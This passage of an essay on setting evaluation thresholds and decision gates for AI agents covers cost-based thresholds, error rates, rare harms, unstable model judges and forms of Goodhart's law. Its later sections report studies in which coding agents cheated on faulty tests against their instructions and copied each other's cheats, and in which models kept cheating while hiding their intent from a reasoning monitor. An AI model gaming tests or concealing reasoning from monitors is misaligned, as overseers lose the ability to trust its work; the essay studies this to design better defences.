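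Few developers are likely to have such records. A developer that released ten models a year would need 12 years to match Netflix's 123 tests, and the link between score and outcome could easily change in that time, as it did for colorectal cancer. If everyone moves to a new model at once, nobody can see what would have happened without it. Models that score too low are never released, so they produce no outcomes.

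Smaller changes, such as new prompts or tools, would provide many more comparisons. But a benchmark that predicts the effect of a new prompt may not predict the effect of a new model, for the reason Prentice gave about blood pressure and cholesterol drugs. The roundtable paper *From More to Better*, by Chou and colleagues, suggests other partial remedies. A developer who uses a model to predict the effects of product changes can check its predictions against experiments that were not used to fit the model. The developer can also try out a random sample of rejected ideas, or run a candidate model on live requests while users see only the current model's answers. Running the candidate this way lets the developer compare the quality of the answers directly at little risk to users, but it can't show how users would have responded.

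Even a good experiment covers only what people use a product for during the experiment. Chou and colleagues describe a two-week test of a coding agent in which people mostly use it for routine debugging. If people later use the agent to move old code to a new system, the test can't show how well it will do that, however many users took part.

The invented company has an easier problem, because it only needs to know whether one agent should merge its changes without review, and it could test that directly. Mistakes in documentation do little harm, so it could take the documentation changes that pass, merge a random half unread and have engineers review the other half as usual. After three months it could compare the halves by changes undone, complaints received and engineer hours spent. It should count every change in each half, including those the reviewers rejected, because review is partly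 meant to keep bad changes out. A good result would support merging documentation changes unread. It would be weak evidence about billing code, where the same experiment might cost the company too much to run.

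## Set the threshold and work out its error rates

The invented company chose its 78% threshold without deciding how much it gains from a good merge or loses from a bad one. If it estimated both amounts, it could calculate a threshold with simple arithmetic. It could then work out how often a gate based on a limited number of tasks would wrongly pass or block an agent.

### A threshold from costs

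Suppose an action gains *B* if it turns out well and loses *C* if it turns out badly, compared with not acting. If the chance of a good result is *p*, the average result of acting is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

which is above zero when

*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

Say that the company gains 1 by merging an acceptable change unread, because no engineer has to read it, and loses 4 by merging a bad one. Merging unread then breaks even when the chance that a change is acceptable is 4 ÷ (1 + 4), or 80%. The maintainers accepted only 60% of the changes that passed the tests, so each unread merge would bring 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1.0 on average. If the company lost only 1 on a bad merge, the break-even chance would be 50%, each merge would gain 0.2 on average, and the company would be right to merge these changes on the same evidence.

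The break-even chance equals the agent's 80% pass rate only by coincidence. The break-even applies to the share of merged changes that are acceptable, which the pass rate does not measure. To set a threshold on the pass rate instead, the company would need to know how the pass rate and that share vary together across many agents. It is simpler to set the threshold on the share itself.

The company can use the same arithmetic to work out how good an extra check would have to be. Of the 400 changes that passed, 240 are acceptable and 160 are bad, and the company can merge at most 60 of the bad ones. If the check stopped no acceptable changes, it would have to stop at least 100 bad ones. If it stopped 24 acceptable changes, it would have to stop at least 106 bad ones.

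People often avoid this calculation by using accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that this treats both kinds of error as equally bad. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers that evaluated yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy.

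The company would choose the worse policy if it relied on accuracy. Merging every change that passes is more accurate than merging nothing (67% against 51%), but with costs of 1 and 4 it loses a total of 400, compared with 0 for merging nothing.

### When people disagree about the costs

A product manager might rate the harm of a bad merge at 2, and a security engineer might rate it at 20. Unread merging breaks even when 67% of changes are acceptable by the manager's figure and 95% by the engineer's, so both should oppose it when only 60% are. It would be worthwhile only if the harm were below 1.5, so the company doesn't need to settle the argument unless someone thinks the harm is that low.

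Disagreement matters more when the company compares tools that estimate a probability for each change, because one tool may be better at a 60% threshold and another at 95%. Flores and colleagues scale the costs so that, at a break-even chance of *c*, a false approval costs *c* and a false block costs 1 − *c*. The average cost per change is then

*c* × (share of changes falsely approved) + (1 − *c*) × (share falsely blocked)

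A tool can be scored by averaging this cost over many values of *c*. Averaging over every value from 0 to 1 ranks tools in the same order as the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). But that average includes thresholds nobody would choose, so Flores and colleagues derive a version that covers only a plausible range.

The method was tested on four models that predict breast cancer. Doctors may offer tamoxifen, a preventive drug, to women whose estimated risk is high enough, but guidance has variously set the threshold at 1.66% and 3%. One model was tuned for a threshold of 2%. It had the worst Brier score over all thresholds, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others (lower is better). Between 1.66% and 3%, however, it performed best, with an average loss about 18% lower than the others. A hospital choosing by the ordinary Brier score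 would have rejected the most useful model for this decision.

This is a good way to compare tools while the costs are in dispute, and it shows at which costs the ranking changes. But someone still has to pick one threshold before the winning tool can be used. Someone could also choose a range that favours the tool they want to win, so people should agree on the range before they see the scores.

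### How often the gate makes mistakes

A gate's operating characteristic is the probability that it passes a system, as a function of the system's true quality. For the company's gate, true quality means the pass rate the agent would have on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. On *n* tasks, the observed rate varies around the true rate *p* with a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For a true rate of 76% and 500 tasks, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points. The 78% threshold is then about 1.05 standard errors above the true rate, so the agent has about a 15% chance of reaching it by luck.

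| True pass rate | Chance of clearing the 78% gate with 500 tasks | With 2,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 74% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 76% | 15% | 2% |
| 78% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 87% | 99% |
| 82% | 99% | over 99.9% |

These figures use a bell-curve approximation, and the exact figures are up to three points higher. With 500 tasks, the gate reliably separates a 74% agent from an 82% agent, but it makes a fair number of mistakes on agents between 76% and 80%. Adding tasks reduces those mistakes, though an agent exactly at the threshold will always pass about half the time.

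*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) points out that each retry gives an agent another chance of being wrongly accepted. If ten versions of the agent all had a true rate of 76% and each faced 500 fresh tasks, the chance that at least one cleared the gate would be about 80%.

Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, worked out error rates for a gate that an IT consulting firm uses. The gate decides whether a new version of a system that answers questions from a client's documents should replace the current one. It estimates the probability that the new version's pass rate is more than three points lower. In its stricter setting, it sends the version to human review if that probability is at least 40% and blocks it at 80%. Zeloni and colleagues compared this with a simple rule that promotes the new version unless its observed pass rate has fallen by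 more than three points. These are their simulated results with 200 test cases per version:

| True change in pass rate | Simple rule promotes | Gate promotes | Gate sends to review | Gate blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points worse | 29.3% | 22.2% | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| None | 82.1% | 76.2% | 21.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 points better | 99.8% | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

Even the stricter gate promoted more than a fifth of the worse versions. Its advantage over the simple rule seems to come mainly from its strictness. When Zeloni and colleagues raised the review threshold to 50%, the gate promoted about as many worse versions as the simple rule did, and sometimes more. A simple rule with a smaller margin might therefore have done as well. The table is still useful whichever rule a company prefers, because it shows how many extra reviews each reduction in false approvals requires.

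### Harms too rare to test for

Suppose the company worries most about the agent deleting customer records. It runs 300 trials and the agent never does so. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no deletions in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit on *p* at 95% confidence is the rate that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small. So 300 clean trials show only that the rate is probably below about 1%. An agent that deleted records once in 1,000 changes would get through 300 trials without a deletion 74% of the time. If it then merged 10,000 changes a year, it would delete records about ten times a year.

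The company would need about 30,000 clean trials to show that the rate is below one in 10,000. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this bound to tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. She credits the bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

Kaur also argues against dismissing clean results altogether, since they are strong evidence about common harms. AdvBench is a set of 520 harmful requests. A model that responded harmfully to 1% of such requests would have a 0.5% chance of passing all 520.

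The number of trials needed depends on the harm rate and on how bad each kind of error would be. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have a certain harm rate or half that rate, and considers a wrong release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. By Kaur's calculation, the evaluator needs 915 clean trials if the higher rate is 1%, but 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

Similar trials provide less evidence than their number suggests. If the company built its 300 trials from 30 templates, ten from each, and results within a template had a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction would divide the number of trials by

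1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

That leaves the equivalent of about 158 independent trials, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.9%.

The limit also covers only the kinds of failure that the trials could reveal. Bhardwaj and colleagues planted 209 defects in work that automated checks were supposed to reject. The checks accepted none, which put the upper limit on their false approval rate at 1.8%. But the team had already used the same defects to repair the checks. When the team planted new kinds of defect without changing the checks, the checks accepted 23.3% of them.

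For rare harms, making each trial more informative may be more practical than running more trials. Kaur gives the illustrative example of an expert attack that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attack of this kind is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts in a test for a harm with a rate of one in 1,000. To use the method, an evaluator would have to measure how often the attack works on models already known to be unsafe, and estimate how often it works on acceptable ones. If it works equally often on both, a failed attack provides no evidence about whether a model is safe.

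### Testing the judge before fixing the threshold

So far, the only source of chance has been the selection of tasks. When a language model does the scoring, the score may also change from one run to the next. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) audited model judges in two preregistered studies, and both studies failed the thresholds that Zhu and Zhang had fixed in writing before collecting the data.

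In the first, a judge saw parts of four solutions to an arithmetic problem and estimated how likely each was to be correct. Zhu and Zhang ranked the solutions by these estimates, then repeated the measurement in the same session. They required a rank correlation of at least 0.90 between the two rankings, but the median over 31 groups of solutions was 0.400.

The estimates were stable, with a median change of less than 0.01. But for 84% of the problems, the four solutions were either all correct or all incorrect, so the judge often gave them almost identical probabilities, and tiny changes in those probabilities changed their order. In simulations with up to 500 samples per measurement, the ranking still never met the threshold in 500 attempts.

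In the second study, a judge ranked ten solutions at a time. The researchers resent 100 identical requests the next day, and the judge returned the same full ranking for 78 of them, below the threshold of 99. Ordinary software checks would have found nothing wrong, because every request had arrived and every reply was in the right format. Disagreement was about the same within a single day in follow-up tests, and models from four providers repeated their rankings 74% to 88% of the time.

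Whether 78% is good enough depends on what the ranking is for. The judge picked the same top solution in 95 of the 100 repeats and put 98.6% of pairs in the same order. A company that only needs the best solution could reasonably set its threshold on how often the top choice stays the same, provided it decides this before seeing the results. Otherwise it will be tempted to pick whichever measure passes.

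The 0.400 comes from one family of models and one kind of artificial problem, with solutions that were often impossible to rank, so it is not an estimate of how reliable judges usually are. In Im's study of customer service agents, a judge nearly always repeated its verdict when it only had to say whether the agent had succeeded. The more general lesson is that Zhu and Zhang set thresholds their judges could not meet. They estimate that a pilot with about 2% of the study's requests would have revealed this.

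Zhu and Zhang therefore recommend three steps:

1. Run a pilot to measure how much scores vary between repeats and how far apart the candidates are.
2. Simulate how often the gate would pass a good measuring instrument and a bad one.
3. Freeze the threshold only if the good one passes at least 90% of the time and the bad one at most 10%.

The company can apply the same standard to its agents. If it counts a true pass rate of 80% as good and 76% as bad, its gate narrowly fails the standard, because it passes an agent at 80% with probability 87% and an agent at 76% with probability 15%. With about 750 tasks instead of 500, the gate would meet both requirements.

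A pilot can also show that a metric shouldn't have a threshold. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*, screened five metrics before using them to rank models that classify Japanese companies' answers to investors. One metric, accuracy on the class where the model did worst, failed because the rarest class had only two examples, so a single answer could move that class's score by 50 points. Another gave credit for near misses, and a model could score 91% on it by always guessing the most common class.

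### Two thresholds and a margin for error

The agent's 400 passes out of 500 give a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 83%. Its score is above 78%, but the company can't be confident that its true pass rate is. *EnterpriseVal* therefore compares thresholds with the less favourable end of the interval. It also sets two thresholds for each metric. A system below the outer threshold is rejected, and one above the inner threshold can be used widely without further controls. A system between them may be used with extra review or a narrower scope, along with a commitment to reach the inner threshold by a set date. The people responsible for the business, the model and the risk agree on both thresholds before they see the results.

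If the company set these thresholds at 75% and 80%, the agent would fall between them, because the lower end of its interval is 76%. The company might then let the agent merge some kinds of change while engineers read a random sample. But the thresholds should apply instead to the share of passing changes that are acceptable, for which the interval is about 55% to 65%. Even the upper end is well below the 80% break-even, so the company doesn't need a larger sample to decide against merging every passing change unread.

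A bank's pilot of EnterpriseVal shows why the interval matters. Two models drafted credit memos, and one metric was the share of required policy items that a checking step found. Llama 4 scored 95% and Gemini 2.5 scored 80.0%, against an inner threshold of "more than 80%". Applied mechanically, the rule would have allowed wide use of Llama on this metric but only conditional use of Gemini. The bank had not recorded the sample sizes, so nobody could tell whether Gemini's true rate was above or below the threshold. According to EnterpriseVal, the sensible response was to grade more items.

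If the company required the lower end of the interval to reach 78%, the agent would have to pass about 409 of the 500 tasks. An agent with a true rate of 76% would almost never do so, but one with a true rate of 80% would do so only about 16% of the time. The company would have replaced most of its false approvals with false blocks. To reduce both, it would have to run more tasks.

### Combining gates

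Companies often require a system to pass several gates, such as one for code quality, one for security and one for cost. If ten independent gates each pass a good system 95% of the time, the chance that it passes all of them is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Two in five good systems would therefore fail at least one gate. The combined pass rate could be as high as 95% if the gates' errors overlap, or as low as 50% if they never coincide. For a good system to pass all ten independent gates 95% of the time, each gate would have to pass it about 99.5% of the time.

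Adding gates doesn't increase false approvals, by contrast, because a bad system has to pass every gate. Bhardwaj and colleagues use this to argue that a company can safely add a model judge to a fixed automated check, as long as a change must pass both. A poor judge, or one an attacker has manipulated, may block good work, but it can't approve anything the check has rejected.

Spotify's rule for product experiments takes account of both effects. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, explain that the company launches a change only if all of the following are true:

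- At least one success metric, such as minutes of music played, has clearly improved.
- Every guardrail metric, such as minutes of podcasts played, is clearly no worse than an agreed margin allows.
- No metric has clearly got worse, including others such as the share of users whose app crashes.
- No check on the experiment itself has failed, such as whether users were divided between the two versions as planned.

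With five success metrics, a useless change has five chances to look successful by luck. To keep the overall risk of this at 5%, Spotify would have to test each metric at the 1% level. The guardrails don't need this correction. A change that harms podcast listening by more than the margin can launch only if the podcast test wrongly passes it, and adding other guardrails doesn't make that more likely.

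The guardrails do need more data. If each of ten independent guardrails has an 80% chance of clearing a harmless change, all ten will clear it less than 11% of the time. Suppose Spotify has five guardrails and wants at least an 80% chance of launching a good change. Considering only the success metrics and guardrails, Schultzberg and colleagues divide the allowed 20% risk of a false block into six equal shares, one for each guardrail and one for the success metrics. Each test then needs about a 97% chance of giving the right answer for a good change, which takes more users. EnterpriseVal suggests limiting the number of gates by using only metrics linked to a serious harm.

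The company could use Spotify's rule for its experiment with documentation changes. Engineer hours saved would be the success metric, and complaints and undone changes would be the guardrails. The company would have to show that any rise in complaints was smaller than a margin it had chosen in advance. Finding no significant rise wouldn't be enough, because a small experiment could easily miss a large one.

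## Predict how the metric will change once it decides

The company measured all its error rates when test results did not decide what was merged. Its maintainers accepted 60% of the changes that passed, but the agent produced those changes while an engineer was still reading every change. Once a pass is enough for a merge, the agent's vendor has a reason to raise the pass rate by any means that works, and the agent may behave differently if its instructions mention the rule. The share of passing changes that maintainers would accept could then fall below 60%, even if the tests stay the same.

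### Three versions of Goodhart's law

People usually call this problem Goodhart's law, but three writers made somewhat different claims. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart claimed that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). For example, a central bank might find that inflation is low when the money supply grows slowly. If it then forces the money supply to grow slowly, banks and borrowers may change their behaviour, and the old relationship may disappear even if nobody cheats.

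The social scientist Donald Campbell (1979) was more concerned with cheating. He argued that the more a number counts in social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. A school might corrupt the number by falsifying its exam results. It might also report honest results but drop art lessons to make room for exam practice, in which case the exam has distorted its teaching.

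The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), writing about audits of British universities, gave the version most people know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, credits Keith Hoskin with a very similar paraphrase from 1996. Strathern's version is too strong if taken literally. Goodhart and Campbell both described tendencies, and a measure can lose part of its link with quality and still be worth using.

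How much a metric loses as a measure once it is used to make decisions depends on the cause. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can operate at once, but each shows up differently in the data.

### Choosing the best of many

In regressional Goodhart, a score reflects quality plus other things, so anyone who selects for a high score also selects for the other things. Suppose the company compares 20 agents, and pass rate and quality have a correlation of 0.6 and are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and so does any weighted sum of the two). If we measure both in standard deviations from the average, an agent with score *s* has an expected quality of 0.6 × *s*. The best of 20 scores is 1.87 on average, so the winner's expected quality is

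0.6 × 1.87 = 1.12

| Agents compared | Best score | Winner's quality | Winner's quality if 1 agent in 1,000 can cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.12 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 1.36 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.31 | 0.00 |

If the company took the scores at face value, it would overrate the best of 20 agents by 0.75 standard deviations and the best of 100 by one standard deviation. The best of 100 is still better than the best of 20, so regressional Goodhart makes the winner fall short of its score but doesn't make it harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents, suggests this is the easiest of the four types to overcome, because anyone who knows the correlation can adjust the score down.

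When this mechanism is at work, the winner does worse than its score suggested but still better than average. Part of the shortfall is the winner's curse again, caused by luck in the choice of tasks. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that part at 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points for the top models on 14 benchmarks. The company can detect that luck by testing on fresh tasks, but it needs its maintainers' verdicts to find out whether an agent merely suits the style of the tests.

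The last column of the table drops the bell-curve assumption and supposes that one agent in 1,000 can get a perfect score whatever its quality. The chance that a group includes such an agent is 2% for 20 agents and 63% for 1,000. If the group includes one, it wins, though its quality is only average. Comparing more agents therefore improves the winner at first and then makes it worse. With 10,000 agents, the winner is about as good as an agent chosen at random.

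Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general result about heavy-tailed errors, which are errors whose probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. They treat a score as quality plus an independent error and study the expected quality of systems that score above a threshold. If the error is light-tailed, like a bell curve, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps rising as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a much lighter tail, expected quality falls back to the average of all systems. In that case, a very high score is far more likely to come from an exceptional error than from exceptional quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes a worse case, in which quality tends to fall as scores rise among the highest-scoring systems.

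Kwa and colleagues also looked at two reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and the scores seemed to be light-tailed. That is reassuring, although the errors probably weren't independent of quality. A pass rate can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense because it can't exceed 100%. But the cheats in the table don't score above 100% either, so the limit doesn't protect against cheating if cheating reaches it more easily than good work does.

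### Private tests on a public leaderboard

A developer can also exploit selection deliberately. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows users two anonymous answers, asks which is better and turns the votes into a rating for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some developers tested many private versions of a model there and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

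LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two ratings had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who can publish the higher of two noisy ratings benefits from the noise.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the benefit, and both have an interest in the answer, since several of the critics work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures for their simulation. In one place they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objects that they chose the simulation's spread of ratings arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive. The experiment allows a rough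 check, because each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical models would look about 20 points better than it was. That is far less than 100 points but more than the gap between the two copies.

LMArena also argues that private testing helps developers find their best model. The calculation for the 20 agents supports this, because choosing among versions that really differ improves quality. Fresh votes on the chosen version then remove the luck from its score and leave the improvement. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's leaderboard policy as of April 2026, still lets developers test several private versions, but treats a score from before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

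### Pushing a score beyond its normal range

In extremal Goodhart, score and quality are related over the usual range, but the relationship changes at the extremes. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, for example, but Manheim notes that very tall people tend to be less coordinated than moderately tall ones.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this happens when developers optimise a language model against a reward model. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard instead. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimised language models to score well on the imitations. At first both scores rose, but later the gold score fell while the imitation's score kept rising.

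One way to optimise is to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the best score. For this method, the results fitted

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is how fast the improvement wears off. The slope of the curve is α − 2β*d*, so the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β). At twice that distance, all the improvement is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000. Larger imitations, trained on more data, gave better results. A penalty for moving far from the original model didn't improve the trade-off and had much the same effect as stopping early.

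They give answer length as an example of how the extremal problem can arise. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length without limit. A model judge could make the same mistake in an evaluation. The sign of this problem is that, among the highest scorers, quality levels off or falls as the score rises, so it is worth having people check some of the top results separately.

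The experiment used GPT-3 models and no human judges, so its exact curves may not apply to current systems. Kwa and colleagues later showed that whether a penalty on distance can guarantee good results depends on the tails of the error. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial behaviour because their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, but it is no longer safe to assume this of current models.

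### Raising the score without raising quality

Causal Goodhart happens when someone raises the score in a way that doesn't raise quality. The simplest case is a teacher who changes pupils' marks. More often, the person acts on something that used to correlate with quality. In Manheim's example, a teacher notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, and so gives marks for asking questions. The pupils will ask more questions, but they may not learn more.

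Singh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained models on data from Chatbot Arena. Raising the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70% increased the models' win rate on ArenaHard, a test designed to resemble the leaderboard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and uses a model as judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the live leaderboard. It still illustrates the pattern to look for, a large gain on the targeted test with little gain on anything else that should have improved with it.

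LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer. Users who chose the public model because of the entry's rating were relying on another version's score.

The company risks adopting an update that raises the pass rate but lowers the share of passing changes that maintainers would accept. If the agent passed 440 tasks instead of 400 and the maintainers accepted only 54% of the passing changes, the number of acceptable changes would fall from 240 to 238, and the number of bad changes that pass would rise from 160 to 202.

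### Agents that cheat on the tests

In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the (possibly untrue) story of officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. On AI leaderboards, voters can exploit the metric. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) used Arena data to simulate attacks such as strategic voting and found that they could move models far up or down the rankings at little cost. The paper did not test these attacks on the live leaderboard, where voters may struggle to tell which model is which.

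The system under test can also exploit the metric. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code or reporting the faulty test, or they could cheat by writing code just to pass that test, which their instructions forbade. Across 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, Vaid varied what the agents knew about the rules and about each other's work.

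One of these experiments closely resembles the company's proposal. Vaid told some agents, working alone, that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of the 68 agents told this, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 that were not. Stating the decision rule was enough to increase cheating, although the rule didn't permit it.

Cheating also spread between agents. When agents could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced the copying but did not stop it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheats in the shared record also cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was marked as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared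 with 2% of the others.

The cheating did not carry over when the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 followed the rule. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Every problem also had a test that an agent could pass only by cheating, so the rates should be much lower in ordinary work.

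The company probably has a few tests that penalise correct code. Its maintainers accepted five changes that had failed, and the tests for those tasks may be at fault. The company should fix the faulty tests before it grants the agent merge rights, and give the agent a way to report others. The usual sign of cheating is code that passes the tests the agent could see but fails new tests of the same behaviour.

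### When aiming at the metric helps

Not every target does harm. If the easiest way to raise a score is to do better work, people should aim at the score. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) work out when a scoring rule can make better work the easiest way to raise the score. In one example, a course has a test and homework. Studying raises both marks, cheating raises only the test mark, and copying answers raises only the homework mark.

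Suppose a grade combines a test mark and one other mark. An hour of studying adds 3 points to both, an hour of cheating adds 4 points to the test mark only, and an hour of copying adds 4 points to the other mark only. If the test counts for 90% of the grade, cheating adds 3.6 points to the grade and studying adds 3, so a student who cares only about the grade will cheat. If the two marks count equally, cheating and copying each add only 2 points, so the student will study. Studying remains the better choice as long as each mark counts for less than 75% of the grade.

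Changing the weights doesn't always work. If cheating and copying each added 7 points an hour, half an hour of each would raise both marks by 3.5, which beats studying whatever the weights are. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, a rule can encourage the desired effort unless people can do better on the things the evaluator measures by switching to undesired effort. If any reasonable rule works, a weighted sum also works.

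The effort that gaming takes also matters in other models of strategic behaviour. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people just short of a threshold choose easy manipulation that might fail over improvement that is certain but takes more effort. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) finds that if gaming is easy enough, no design can sustain an incentive to improve. The company should therefore be most suspicious of an agent that used to score 77% and now scores 79%.

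Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI developers. They assume that each developer's model has some underlying quality, and that the developer can put effort into raising its benchmark score without improving that quality. Under current rules there is generally no stable outcome, because a developer can often gain by doing just enough to overtake the next one, which then has a reason to respond. The outcome changes if the evaluator first gives every model the same training on the benchmark's kind of task, as Hardt and others proposed to fix inconsistent rankings. Further training of this kind then adds so little that no developer bothers, and the models rank by underlying quality. In one case study, after 3,000 steps of shared training, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking. The result assumes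 that one quality determines the correct order, which may not hold for safety.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) found that developers improved most in the categories where they lagged, while keeping their particular strengths. This is some evidence from real competition that leaderboards need not make all models alike. But the study measured improvement partly by Arena ratings, so some of the progress may have come from learning to please Arena's voters.

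### Defences and what they cost

A secret test is the most obvious defence, since nobody can train on questions they haven't seen. The company could show the agent some tests while it works and base the merge decision on others. But Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that people can learn about a hidden rule by watching its decisions, and that insiders gain an advantage over everyone else. If the agent gets a detailed error message after each failure, the messages will soon reveal what the hidden tests check. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking a score, and it may not help with a model that detects when it is being tested.

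Manheim therefore recommends using a secret metric once and then changing it. Each change requires writing new tasks, and the new scores are no longer comparable with the old ones. If the agent passes 80% of the old tasks and 72% of the new ones, the new tasks may be harder, or the agent may have learned the old ones. Running an older model that came out before either set existed on both sets would help distinguish these explanations. If its score falls by a similar amount, the new tasks are probably harder.

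Using several metrics makes gaming harder if each has different weaknesses. Manheim warns that adding exams in more subjects does nothing about cheating if students can cheat in all of them. For the company, the most useful addition would be maintainers' verdicts on a sample of changes, because code that only passes the tests is unlikely to satisfy a careful reader. However, each new metric costs money and needs its own defences against gaming, and any metric used as a gate blocks some good work.

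Random audits are a cheap way to get those verdicts. Suppose the agent merges 400 changes a month and maintainers read 20 of them, chosen at random. If 10% of the changes contain a cheat that a reader would notice, the chance of finding at least one in a month is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If only 1% do, the chance is 18%. The audit would also take a long time to detect a fall in the acceptance rate from 60% to 54%, a difference of about one change in 20. An audit may deter a vendor that fears losing the contract, but it might not deter an agent that carries no memory from one task to the next. Rejected cheats can still spread, so the company should remove them from any record that other agents read. Warnings may also help. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning from an honest agent, and 2 after a second.

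The last defence is to keep the deciding metric out of training. Vaid describes a 2025 study by Baker and others in which a monitor detected cheating by reading a model's reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor part of the training reward and optimised hard, the models went on cheating but stopped revealing their intention in their reasoning, which made the monitor less useful. Holding a metric back has a drawback, because a measure good enough to decide a release would often be a good training signal too, and a developer that finds a fault has to correct it by some other means. A buyer also can't easily check that a vendor has kept its promise not to train on a metric, but the buyer can write the deciding tests itself and never send them to the vendor.

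## Choose how much the metric may decide

Every defence against gaming costs something, and a company needs fewer of them if less depends on the metric. It can choose from four levels of authority:

| Authority | What follows from the score | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | People see the score, and nothing follows automatically | The score is reliable enough to be worth reading |
| Send to review | A bad score makes a person look at the case | Cases with bad scores deserve attention more often than others |
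| Block | A bad score stops the action | Very few of the cases with bad scores are good |
| Approve | A good score lets the action go ahead without review | Very few of the cases with good scores are bad, even after people learn the rule |

Chou and colleagues argue that each metric should have a clear role in decisions. A new evaluation may cover a new use of a product, but it makes the overall results harder to interpret. They disagreed about how to keep the number of evaluations under control. Some wanted better software for running and inspecting many of them, and others wanted to measure how closely each metric tracks long-term goals such as keeping users. A team can label each metric with one of the four levels without settling that disagreement. "Observe" is a sensible default when nobody can explain a metric's role.

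### Blocking and approving need different evidence

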